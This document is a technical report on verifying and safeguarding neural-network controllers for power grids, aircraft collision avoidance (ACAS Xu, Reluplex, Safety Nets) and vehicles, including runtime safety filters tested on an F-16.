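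The researchers next retrained the first controller with the attacker present, a method known as adversarial training. In a separate round of tests, it did better both with and without attacks:

| Test | Score before | Score after | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 41.2 | 56.3 | 738 | 864 |
| Random disconnections | −72.1 | −24.1 | 65 | 308 |
| Trained attacker | −76.5 | −39.0 | 46 | 333 |

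Adversarial training made the controller last about seven times as long under attack, but it still failed after 28 hours on average. Training with random disconnections helped somewhat against random disconnections but did not protect the controller against the trained attacker, and its score fell to −85.7.

Pan and colleagues also found that an attacker trained against one controller could defeat others, so an operator cannot rely on keeping a network's parameters secret to protect it. The winning controller scored far above a third-placed one on an undisturbed grid but did worse under two of the three attackers they tried, so a better score in normal conditions did not mean greater resilience.

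The experiments lack a comparison with human operators or conventional software facing the same disconnections. Losing a critical line is difficult for any controller, which may explain some of the drop in scores.

A difference in task probably explains why controllers failed in the competition, while a network in the ISO New England study handled every new outage in one step. The New England controller had to correct one snapshot, after which the episode ended. The competition controllers had to run a grid for up to three days, during which each action affected later ones and small mistakes could accumulate. The competition task is closer to what a fully autonomous controller would have to do.

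More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *RL2Grid*, a benchmark built with several European grid operators, tests controllers on standardised tasks with operators' own safety constraints. *RL2Grid* (2025) reports that existing methods struggle with the complex dynamics, uncertainty, long-term goals and hard physical limits of real grids.

### Stability and human correction

Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, point out that deep reinforcement learning controllers trained only to avoid overloads may choose conditions in which the grid is prone to oscillate. As an example of how solving one problem can worsen another, they cite the Iberian blackout, where operators' measures against oscillation also raised the voltage.

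Their reward includes the damping ratio, which measures how quickly an oscillation dies away. In one simulated case, the new controller left the grid with a damping ratio of 15.4 percent, compared with 7.8 percent under a policy that acts only when a line is overloaded or would be after one outage. An oscillation would therefore shrink in one cycle to about 38 percent of its size with the new controller and 61 percent under the other policy. In all 20 cases the researchers examined, the grid could also withstand a longer short circuit with the new controller before losing stability.

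They tested this only on a nine-bus grid, and training took an average of 15 hours. Training on the 200-bus steady-state grid in the ISO New England study took about 25 minutes, although the hardware and the number of training steps differed. The reward also has no direct term for high voltage, apart from a limit on the generators' settings, so it would need another objective to handle a collapse like the Iberian one.

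The second study, *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026), concerns unsafe actions during training. It simulates a small, 13-node local network in which a controller switches capacitors and operates batteries. Before each action takes effect in training, a power-flow program predicts the voltages. If any would fall outside 0.95 to 1.05 per unit, a correction module replaces the action with a safer one. It tries switching capacitors first, then adjusts the batteries. The algorithm stores both the rejected action and its replacement, and gives the rejected one a lower reward.

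What the researchers call human guidance comes from a software module that imitates an operator. The module has an accurate simulator and never loses patience, so the experiment does not show how well real operators would do the job.

They then switched off the corrections and tested the trained controller on its own. No voltage left the permitted range in 50 simulated days. With three standard training methods, between 0.4 and 2.8 percent of voltages had fallen outside it, and with an earlier method that used rule-based correction, about 0.36 percent had. The result is encouraging, but the largest deviation was 0.0489 per unit against a limit of 0.05, which leaves little room for any difference between the real network and the simulated one.

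### The arguments for and against learned control

Supporters of deep reinforcement learning argue that conventional methods cannot keep up with grids that have a lot of wind and solar power. Operators often follow rules that engineers set in advance for the worst conditions they expected. These rules can be too cautious on ordinary days and unsafe on unexpected ones. Software could instead calculate the best settings for current conditions, but the full equations are difficult to solve quickly. According to Diao and colleagues, nearly all commercial tools in 2020 used a simplified model to save time. The usual simplification ignores reactive power and differences in voltage, which a voltage controller needs to manage.

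The slow calculations happen during training, so a trained network can respond in milliseconds without simplifying the grid in this way. It can also coordinate many devices at once. Its speed is an advantage over software that optimises a whole grid, but not over local automatic regulators, which already respond within seconds. The formula that the Iberian panel recommended for wind and solar plants is equally quick to calculate, and anyone can read it.

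A learned controller still needs an accurate model of the grid for training. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic* says that a high-fidelity simulator is important and recommends updating the neural network daily as conditions change. Regular updates help with distribution shift, but each one produces a different network, so engineers cannot assume that earlier test results, or a formal proof about the earlier parameters, still apply.

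The strongest argument against giving such a network sole control is that the best evidence that it works comes from settled grids, where it is least needed because operators have minutes to act and a power-flow program can check every command. There is little evidence that its commands would be right in a fast collapse, when a 20-millisecond response would be most valuable. Any check during a collapse would also have to be automatic, such as a safety filter.

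### What operators use in 2026

For now, most grid operators seem to be interested in AI assistants. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues worked with the French and Dutch grid operators, RTE and TenneT, among others, on *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*. They report that power grid engineers still explore possible solutions by hand, check them in simulations and have limited access to decision-support tools. For overloaded lines, they propose a system that recommends actions to a human operator and learns from whether the operator accepts or rejects them.

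They also use a measure that shows when this arrangement can work:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

If an overloaded line will disconnect automatically in ten minutes and a power station needs six minutes to change its output, the operator has four minutes to consider the recommendation. If the action takes longer than the time available, the operator has to decide before the first sign of trouble, based on a forecast.

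The 2026 studies of stability and human correction still use simulated grids of 9 and 13 nodes. The control-centre prototypes in China are still the closest published work to real use, and even there the network appears only to propose settings every few minutes. Shi and colleagues, whose results are among the most favourable, list closing the gap between simulation and operation as future work.

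## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation researchers have concentrated on checking neural networks before they are used in flight, because two aircraft on a collision course may have only seconds to react. A grid operator with minutes to spare can instead run a network's proposed settings through a conventional program before using them. The main test case in aviation is a set of neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The networks are small enough for formal verification and have become one of the most popular benchmarks for verification methods.

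### A table too large for aircraft computers

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems designed to replace TCAS, which large airliners carry today. TCAS follows written rules, while ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that a computer calculated in advance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how designers make the table.

They first divide all possible encounters into a finite set of states, each with its own distance, speeds and directions. They assign a large cost to a collision and smaller costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory, which is a recommended manoeuvre. The computer then starts from the moment of collision and works backwards in time, calculating a cost for every advisory in every state:

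expected cost = cost of the advisory + sum of (probability of each next state × cost of that state)

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and a turn advisory a penalty of 1. If the chance of a collision is 5 percent when the aircraft flies straight on and 1 percent when it turns, the expected penalties are 50 and 11, so the system advises a turn. In flight, the system only has to look up the penalties near its current state, average them to allow for uncertain measurements, and pick the advisory with the lowest result.

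The drawback is the amount of memory the tables need. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw calculation fills hundreds of gigabytes, and that the table for horizontal manoeuvres still exceeds 2 gigabytes after engineers thinned it out by a factor of about 180. The latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 megabytes of memory.

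Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proposed replacing the table with neural networks trained to reproduce its costs. In their simulations, the networks performed as well as the table. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes, and the researchers concluded that existing aircraft computers could run them.

### Forty-five small networks

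The prototype uses seven inputs. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives the ranges below, which come from the networks' training data.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | all directions |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | all directions |
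| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude | nine values, 0 to 100 s |
| Previous advisory | five values |

The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of the last two inputs (9 × 5). The network for the current combination receives the other five inputs and returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system makes a new decision every second.

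Each network has six layers of 50 units and about 13,300 parameters, or roughly 600,000 in all 45.

### How much time there is

If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,200 feet per second each, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet per second. They close the full 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) in 25 seconds, which allows about 25 decisions.

Not all of that time is usable, because a turning aircraft needs a while to move sideways. Aviation authorities count an encounter as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For a short turn, with the turn rate in radians per second, the sideways movement is roughly:

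½ × speed × turn rate × time²

At 1,200 feet per second, a strong turn moves the aircraft 500 feet sideways in 4 seconds, so the available time is about 21 seconds. An aircraft flying at 140 feet per second needs about 12 seconds to move that far sideways. These are worst cases for the prototype. The later ACAS Xu standard covers lower speeds and a longer range, and its fastest head-on encounter lasts about 42 seconds.

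The designers of TCAS assume that a pilot takes five seconds to respond, so a remote pilot normally has time to follow an advisory. Questioning the advisory is harder, because the pilot would need to work out from a display whether a different turn was better while the distance between the aircraft shrinks by almost half a mile every second. Pilots' procedures also discourage questioning, since they give collision advisories priority over instructions from air traffic control. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the crew of one followed the controller's instructions, which conflicted with TCAS. The pilot is therefore a weak safeguard against a wrong advisory.

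### The standard uses tables

The standardised version of ACAS Xu does not rely on these networks. RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, and its European counterpart were scheduled to consider the standard for joint approval on 9 September 2020, according to an RTCA committee record (2021). They published it that December. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the logic used in operation as certified lookup tables. Katz, Moss and colleagues also describe ACAS X as table-based and mention networks only as a way of compressing the tables that researchers have explored.

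The tables may also be compressible without neural networks. Boniol and colleagues converted each table into a binary decision diagram, a sequence of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches are stored only once. This reduced each of the five tables from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes without changing any advisory. The diagrams store only the best advisory, not the costs of the others, so they cannot yet handle encounters with several intruders at once.

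The same team compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of states where the tables advise no turn, but in only 57 to 70 percent of states where the tables require one. An average over all states would not show this difference, because most states need no turn.

The tables have ten settings for the time until vertical separation is lost and the networks have nine, so the networks may have learned from a different version, which could account for some of the disagreement. Many of the differences could also be minor, such as a weak turn in place of a strong one, which would explain why the networks did well in simulation. But a system with this much disagreement needs other evidence that its advisories are safe.

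### A proof with two units

A test checks one input at a time, whereas formal verification covers every input in a range. Verification is possible because each unit in these networks calculates a weighted sum and applies a simple function, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. For any combination of units that are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula.

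The toy braking network from the start of this report has two such units, where *g* is the gap in tens of metres and *s* the closing speed in tens of metres per second:

unit A = max(0, −0.3*g* + 1.2*s* + 0.4)

unit B = max(0, 0.5*g* − 0.9*s* − 0.6)

braking = 2.4 × A − 1.1 × B

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the car never speeds up (the braking command is never negative) at gaps of up to 30 metres and closing speeds of 5 to 10 metres per second.

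1. The sum in unit A is smallest when *g* = 3 and *s* = 0.5, where it equals 0.1. Unit A is therefore always on.
2. Unit B can be on or off, so the engineer has to consider two cases.
3. If B is off, braking is 2.4 × A, which is at least 0.24. The property holds.
4. If B is on, braking is −1.27*g* + 3.87*s* + 1.62. At *g* = 3 and *s* = 0.5 this is −0.255, so the property fails.

The proof attempt has produced a counterexample in which a car 30 metres behind another, and closing at 5 metres per second, speeds up. If the engineer reduces the maximum gap to 25 metres, the lowest braking value becomes 0.6 with B off and 0.38 with B on, and the proof succeeds. The proof covers every gap and speed in the range, including those between test points. The engineer does not need to know why training produced these weights.

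### What Reluplex proved

Each of the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network can be on or off, which gives at most 2³⁰⁰ combinations. That number has 91 digits, far too many combinations to check one by one.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that avoids most of these cases. The program searches for an input that would violate the property, and at first it treats each unit's sum and output as unconnected. This leaves a linear problem, which standard methods solve quickly. The program then repairs units whose output does not match their sum, and splits a unit into on and off cases only if it has needed repair five times. Each split also narrows the possible values of other units, and many of them turn out to be always on or always off, like unit A above. The researchers often found that splitting about 10 percent of the units settled the rest.

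They tested ten properties, six of which are shown here.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" always has a good score | 45 | Proved for 41; 4 ran out of time | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; violated by 35 | 23 hours |
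| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The other four properties held for every network tested. The researchers judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory and may therefore keep turning when the intruder is far away. Someone who knows about flying has to judge whether a violation matters, because a mathematical proof cannot settle that. The proofs themselves could also be wrong, because Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Its developers kept the rounding errors small but could not rule out a wrong result.

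The computing times vary widely even though all the networks are the same size. Verifying such a network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and the number of on-off combinations doubles with every added unit. Reluplex handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, but some of its searches on 300-unit networks ran out of time.

### One decision and a whole encounter

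Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision. A network that always advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead satisfies the first property in the table, but the aircraft could still collide. The turn might be too weak or in the wrong direction, or the network might reverse it ten seconds later.

To prove that the system prevents collisions, researchers have to analyze the networks in a closed loop with a model of how aircraft move. An encounter can include more than a hundred decisions in a row, possibly from several of the 45 networks.

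Bak and Tran set out to prove that the prototype was safe in this sense. They made several assumptions that favoured the system:

- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The aircraft's sensors are perfect.
- The aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once.
- Only the distance at each full second counts, so a near miss between two seconds goes unnoticed.

A real system has to handle much worse conditions, but if the networks fail under these, the cause cannot be a late pilot or a noisy sensor.

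### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran started from the possible collisions and worked backwards, because simulating forwards from every possible encounter would take far too long, since most encounters end harmlessly. They also rounded the aircraft's position, heading and speed to a grid before passing them to a network, which is called quantisation. This left the networks unchanged but gave them a finite number of possible inputs, so the researchers could run them on each one.

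Their method works as follows:

1. Divide all the near mid-air collisions into small groups with similar positions, speeds and headings. The first attempt had 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, assume a last advisory and calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the states in which a network really does give that advisory.
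4. Repeat for the second before that, and so on.
5. If no earlier states remain, the system cannot reach that collision. If the path leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, the system can start from a safe distance and still collide.

A path of the second kind shows only that the rounded version fails, so Bak and Tran replayed each one with the original networks and exact inputs. If the aircraft missed each other in the replay, they made the grid finer and tried again.

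The first attempt usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also happened with the original networks.

### A turn into the intruder's path

In one of these collisions, both aircraft are at the same altitude. The unmanned aircraft flies at 114 feet per second, and the intruder approaches from behind, slightly to the left, at 1,100 feet per second.

| Time (s) | Distance (ft) | Advisory |
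|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 | Clear of conflict |
| 7 | 54,540 | Weak right |
| 54 | 7,604 | Strong right |
| 58 | 3,418 | Weak right |
| 60 | 1,299 | Strong right |
| 61 | 254 | Near mid-air collision |

The aircraft had cleared the intruder's path before the first turn. If both had flown straight from their starting positions, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart. Instead, the system kept the aircraft turning right for 54 seconds, through almost 90 degrees, and brought it back in front of the intruder.

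A pilot had plenty of time to intervene here but little reason to, because the advice was consistent for 47 seconds and a gentle turn away from an approaching aircraft looks sensible. Every advisory in the sequence might pass a check that evaluates each decision separately.

The intruder's speed in this example, 1,100 feet per second (about 650 knots), exceeds the published standard's limit of 600 knots. Another of the collisions falls within the standard's limits, with the unmanned aircraft flying at 111 feet per second and the intruder at 390. In that 159-second encounter, the advisory jumped from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean straight behind, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this the likely cause.

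This shows that engineers can sometimes diagnose an opaque network from its behaviour, but in the first example the behaviour gives no clue to the cause. Bak and Tran did not run the same encounters with the original table, so the networks may have introduced these faults or inherited them from the table.

Random testing would probably have missed most of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations, the same number that developers had used to evaluate the original networks. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions, nearly all with a very fast intruder and a very slow unmanned aircraft. With changing altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about seven collisions in 150 million simulations. The fastest unmanned aircraft in those seven flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with one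 flying at 964 feet per second.

In their own simulations, the developers drew encounters from realistic traffic and measured how much the system reduced the overall risk of collision. A system can reduce that overall risk and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

### Where the proof succeeded

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the unmanned aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They used a finer grid, with steps of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This time the proof succeeded, after 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed again.

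The successful proof applies only to the quantised version, under the same favourable assumptions. It also has little practical use for ACAS Xu as standardised, because the permitted range ends at 600 knots (1,013 feet per second) and the proof covers only the top 13 feet per second of it. A second proof took about a minute and used more realistic speeds, but it covers only one pair, 200 and 185 feet per second.

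Still, the method is useful for certification because it only needs to run the networks, so it works for any size or design as long as they have few inputs. Engineers can also choose to fly the quantised version, which usually performs slightly worse, so that the proof applies to the system they actually use.

### Safety Nets

In August 2026, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published another approach to the problem. They aim to ensure that a compressed system always gives the same advisory as the table by storing the network's mistakes. They do not discuss the collisions that Bak and Tran reported.

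The Safety Net method runs the trained network on every grid point in the original table. Wherever the network's advisory differs from the table's, it stores the table's advisory in a small second table. In flight, the system rounds its measurements to the nearest grid point and checks the second table first. If it finds an entry, it uses that advisory, and otherwise it uses the network's. A badly trained network is then no less accurate than a good one, but it needs a larger second table.

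They tested this on two simplified open-source systems inspired by ACAS X prototypes, one for turns and one for climbs and descents:

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
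| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A mebibyte (MiB) is slightly more than a megabyte. Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with their figure of at least 4,096 MiB for a version of ACAS X that uses only tables. By that comparison, the Safety Nets are about 860 and 18 times smaller.

The comparison makes the Safety Nets look better than they should, because the 4,096 MiB is for a much larger problem. The simplified system for turns fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, whereas ACAS Xu must cover all speeds up to 600 knots. A plain list with one byte for the advisory at each grid point would give exactly the same answers as the Safety Nets and take up only about 2 MiB for the smaller one and 35 MiB for the larger. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the larger Safety Net to about 20 MiB, making it smaller than its list, but the smaller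 Safety Net would still be larger than its list.

They acknowledge that a full-scale version would be much larger and present the work as a demonstration of the method. It is therefore unclear whether networks would save any memory at full scale, particularly since Boniol and colleagues have compressed the five actual ACAS Xu tables to about 12 megabytes in total without networks.

The guarantee of correct advisories covers only the grid points, and real aircraft are almost always somewhere between them. In the system for turns, the grid has steps of 9 degrees in direction, so rounding can shift an intruder by up to 4.5 degrees, which is more than 3,000 feet sideways at a distance of 40,000 feet. The original table-based design handles this by averaging between neighbouring grid points, which the Safety Net does not do. An earlier Safety Net by another team came with a proof of agreement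 for whole regions between the points, but only for aircraft at the same altitude and at one fixed pair of speeds.

The other limit is that a network can agree with the table and still be unsafe. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten Reluplex properties on the ACAS Xu tables and found that four failed in at least one table. One of these was the rule that a nearby intruder approaching from the left should lead to a strong right turn. Reluplex had proved this rule for the one network on which it was tested. In such a case, the network may satisfy the rule while the table breaks it, and a Safety Net would then make the network match the table, even though doing so breaks the rule.

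That does not prove that the tables are dangerous. The Reluplex researchers wrote their properties for particular networks, and Boniol and colleagues applied them more widely. Breaking a simple rule may also be justified when a table is designed to balance collision risk against unnecessary alerts. But somebody has to decide whether the table or the rule defines correct behaviour, and a proof of agreement cannot settle that.

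Researchers could in principle use Bak and Tran's method to search a finished Safety Net system for collisions, because a Safety Net rounds its inputs to a grid, as the method requires. Christensen and colleagues have not reported such a test. They argue that checking every grid point meets several objectives in the machine learning guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator.

### Proof without understanding

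The ACAS Xu networks are still opaque, but researchers have proved that some of their properties hold for every input in a stated range. This weakens the case for banning a network outright because it is opaque. Bak and Tran's attempted proof failed, but it was still useful because it produced specific encounters that engineers can replay and try to fix.

However, a proof holds only if its assumptions do. Someone has to state the property, set the range of inputs and supply a model of how the equipment moves. The collisions were so convincing because they occurred even under favourable assumptions. A proof of safety under those assumptions is less convincing, because a real intruder may turn and a real pilot may respond late. A safety filter can cover some of what the proof leaves out.

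All of this is much harder for a network that reads camera images. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs. If each could take 50 values, a computer could practically run a network on all of the roughly 310 million combinations. A small black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. Even if each pixel could only be fully black or fully white, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures.

Methods like Reluplex do not need to try every input, and researchers have been adapting them to images. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, presents a framework for verifying convolutional networks, which engineers commonly use for images. But these methods need a precise statement of what to prove. An engineer can write "a gap of up to 25 metres and a closing speed of 5 to 10 metres per second" as a range of numbers. Nobody knows how to write a range of pixel values that includes every view of an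 aircraft ahead, in any light and weather, and nothing else.

Researchers can prove the more limited property that small changes to one particular picture do not change the output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of this kind for some ACAS Xu inputs. For a camera, such a proof would help against adversarial inputs within the proof's limit on the size of the change, but it would not cover the next picture, taken from a different angle or in fog.

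Even describing the operating conditions in ordinary terms is difficult. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) points out that these descriptions are often incomplete, and that some dependencies between conditions, such as those through the weather, are almost impossible to define in advance. Without a proof, engineers have to rely on test data that represents the conditions well. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many existing measures of how well data covers the conditions work poorly when there are many inputs.

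Engineers can avoid part of the problem by dividing the system in two. One network estimates an object's distance and speed from the camera image, and a second, smaller controller uses those estimates to choose an action. Engineers can then verify the controller as Bak and Tran did. The proof holds only while the first network's estimates stay within the error that the proof allows. If that network fails to detect the other aircraft, the verified controller will advise flying straight on, as it is designed to do when the path is clear.

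## Safety filters that check a network's commands as it runs

A safety filter checks each of the network's commands before it reaches the equipment and replaces an unsafe one within the same control cycle, so nobody has to react in time. The network stays opaque, but engineers need to analyse only the filter, which may consist of a few equations. A filter checks only one command at a time, whereas the ACAS Xu proofs had to cover every command a network might give.

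### Switching to a backup controller

The older form of safety filter, known as the Simplex architecture, hands control to a different controller. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, dates the design to 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, such as a neural network; a simpler controller that is safe but less capable; and a monitor that selects which one is in control.

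The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover, so engineers calculate the states from which recovery is possible. For an inverted pendulum, which is a rod balanced on its end, these are the angles and speeds at which the simple controller can still stop it from falling. Nesti and colleagues tested such a monitor on a real inverted pendulum and on a rover with a camera and a laser scanner. The rover's surroundings were too complicated for this calculation, so its monitor enforced operating limits. The team also ran the network and the monitor in separate, isolated parts of the computer, so that a late output from the network, or an attacker who has taken it over, cannot stop the monitor from switching.

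*Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (Shahna and Mattila, 2025) applies a similar design to a 6,000-kilogram wheeled machine. In normal conditions, the machine is driven by a network trained on a million recorded pairs of speeds and motor commands. If the speed strays too far from its target, the monitor turns the network off for the rest of the session and starts a controller that is less accurate but handles disturbances better. If the error passes a second limit, the machine shuts down, which works only because the machine is safe when stopped.

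The F-16 fighter has a conventional system that works on the same principle but overrides a pilot instead of a network. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up when it predicts a crash into the ground. High g-forces can make pilots lose consciousness, so the system cannot depend on the pilot to respond.

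Switching to a backup has drawbacks. The network can operate only within the region that engineers have certified for the backup, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. If engineers calculate that region too cautiously, the network goes unused in states it could have handled. Switching back and forth can also make a system unstable. Shahna and Mattila avoid this by never switching back.

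### Changing a command as little as possible

The newer form keeps the network in charge and changes its command only as far as a safety rule requires. The rule usually involves a control barrier function, a number *h* that the filter calculates from the system's state. It is zero or more in safe states and negative in all others. From the commands that the equipment can carry out, the filter picks the one closest to the network's that satisfies:

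rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*

The constant *α* sets how fast *h* may fall. Far from danger, *h* is large and may fall quickly, but at the edge of the safe states, where *h* is zero, it must not fall.

Suppose a car is *d* metres from a stationary obstacle and approaching at *v* metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by at most 7 metres per second every second, so it needs *v*²/14 metres to stop. The distance to spare is:

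*h* = *d* − *v*²/14

If the car brakes at a rate *u*, the gap shrinks by *v* metres every second and the stopping distance by *v* × *u*/7, so *h* changes at a rate of −*v* + *v* × *u*/7. Putting this into the rule gives the weakest braking that the filter accepts:

*u* ≥ 7 × (1 − *α* × *h*/*v*)

At 14 metres per second (50 kilometres an hour), the car needs 14 metres to stop. Each row below shows a separate situation at that speed, with *α* set to 0.5 per second.

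| Gap (m) | Distance to spare, *h* (m) | Weakest braking allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 42 | −3.5 (the car may speed up) |
| 42 | 28 | 0 |
| 30 | 16 | 3 |
| 21 | 7 | 5.25 |
| 14 | 0 | 7 |
| 10 | −4 | 8 (more than the brakes can do) |

At 30 metres, the filter raises a braking command from 1 to 3 but leaves a command of 5 unchanged. Under this rule *h* never reaches zero, because the rate at which it may fall shrinks as *h* does. A car that starts with 16 metres to spare still has at least 9.7 metres after one second and 5.9 after two.

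This filter prevents collisions but doesn't correct other mistakes. The eight-parameter braking network described earlier makes the car accelerate when it is 50 metres behind another car and closing at 5 metres per second. The filter would allow this because the car has 48 metres to spare, and would intervene only if the car kept accelerating.

The hard part is choosing *h*. If *h* were only the gap, it would shrink at *v* metres per second regardless of how hard the car was braking at that moment, so the rule could not select a braking command. Including the stopping distance in *h* solves this for a car, and *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the method in simulations of adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Many other systems have no formula like the one for stopping distance. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon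 and colleagues, 2026) reviews filters that instead simulate a backup manoeuvre from the current state. One common choice for *h* is the smallest safety margin during that manoeuvre.

### Flight tests on an F-16

Singletary and colleagues tested a filter of this kind, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. They report that this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. The X-62 can also fly under AI control, but these tests did not involve a neural network.

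The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. Guardrails blends the pilot's command with the one that would start this turn:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

*λ* = *e*^(−*β* × *h*) if *h* is positive, and 1 otherwise

Suppose *β* is 0.5, the pilot commands a roll towards a forbidden area at 20 degrees per second, and the backup command is to roll away at 10. When *h* is 2, *λ* is 0.37 and the aircraft still rolls towards the area at about 9 degrees per second. When *h* has dropped to 0.5, *λ* is 0.78 and the aircraft rolls away at about 3 degrees per second.

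The team completed 14 tests in five flights. They covered these limits, alone and in combination:

| Limit | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load of 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The filter capped the command at 4 g, but the measured load briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g |
| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed within the limits but bounced up and down near them |
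| Boundary of a forbidden area | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll into it for about 25 seconds | The filter turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary and held almost full control while the pilot pushed |

The filter intervened intermittently. In one test that combined all three kinds of limit, it began to take over after about 100 seconds, gave control back at 150 and took over again at 180. In a ten-minute test, it took and returned control repeatedly. During the altitude test, the pilot always kept some control, as the team had wanted. This shared control also caused the bouncing, because the command kept shifting between the pilot's push towards the limit and the filter's push back.

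The excess g-loads had a different cause. Guardrails limited the command rather than the load itself, and the real control system overshot in a way the filter's simple model did not predict. The filter also acted earlier than necessary near the altitude floor, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. The model treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind and changes in airspeed, so the mathematical guarantee holds only approximately for the real aircraft.

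A pilot trying to break the rules is a good stand-in for an untrustworthy network, because the filter works the same way whoever issues the command. But a network's output can jump from one cycle to the next in ways that a pilot's hand on the stick cannot, and the tests did not cover that. The lead author also runs a company that develops safety filters. Still, the tests are evidence that such a filter can keep a fast aircraft within its limits when the pilot is determined to exceed them.

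### A shield for a simulated grid

The evidence for power grids comes from simulation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a controller that combines a network trained by deep reinforcement learning with a "shield". The network usually chooses to disconnect a line or do nothing. Before each action, the shield simulates the grid one step ahead, as a cautious operator would with a power-flow program. If any line would carry more than 98 percent of its capacity, the shield blocks the action and the controller does nothing.

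Malik tested the controllers on a small grid for up to 200 steps, first in normal conditions and then after disconnecting a line:

| Controller | Steps survived, normal | Peak line load, normal | Steps survived, line out | Peak line load, line out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 164 | 92% | 50 | 121% |
| Random actions with the shield | 102 | 96% | | |
| Learned policy with the shield | 188 | 89% | 158 | 114% |
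| Two-level policy with the shield | | | 200 | 85% |

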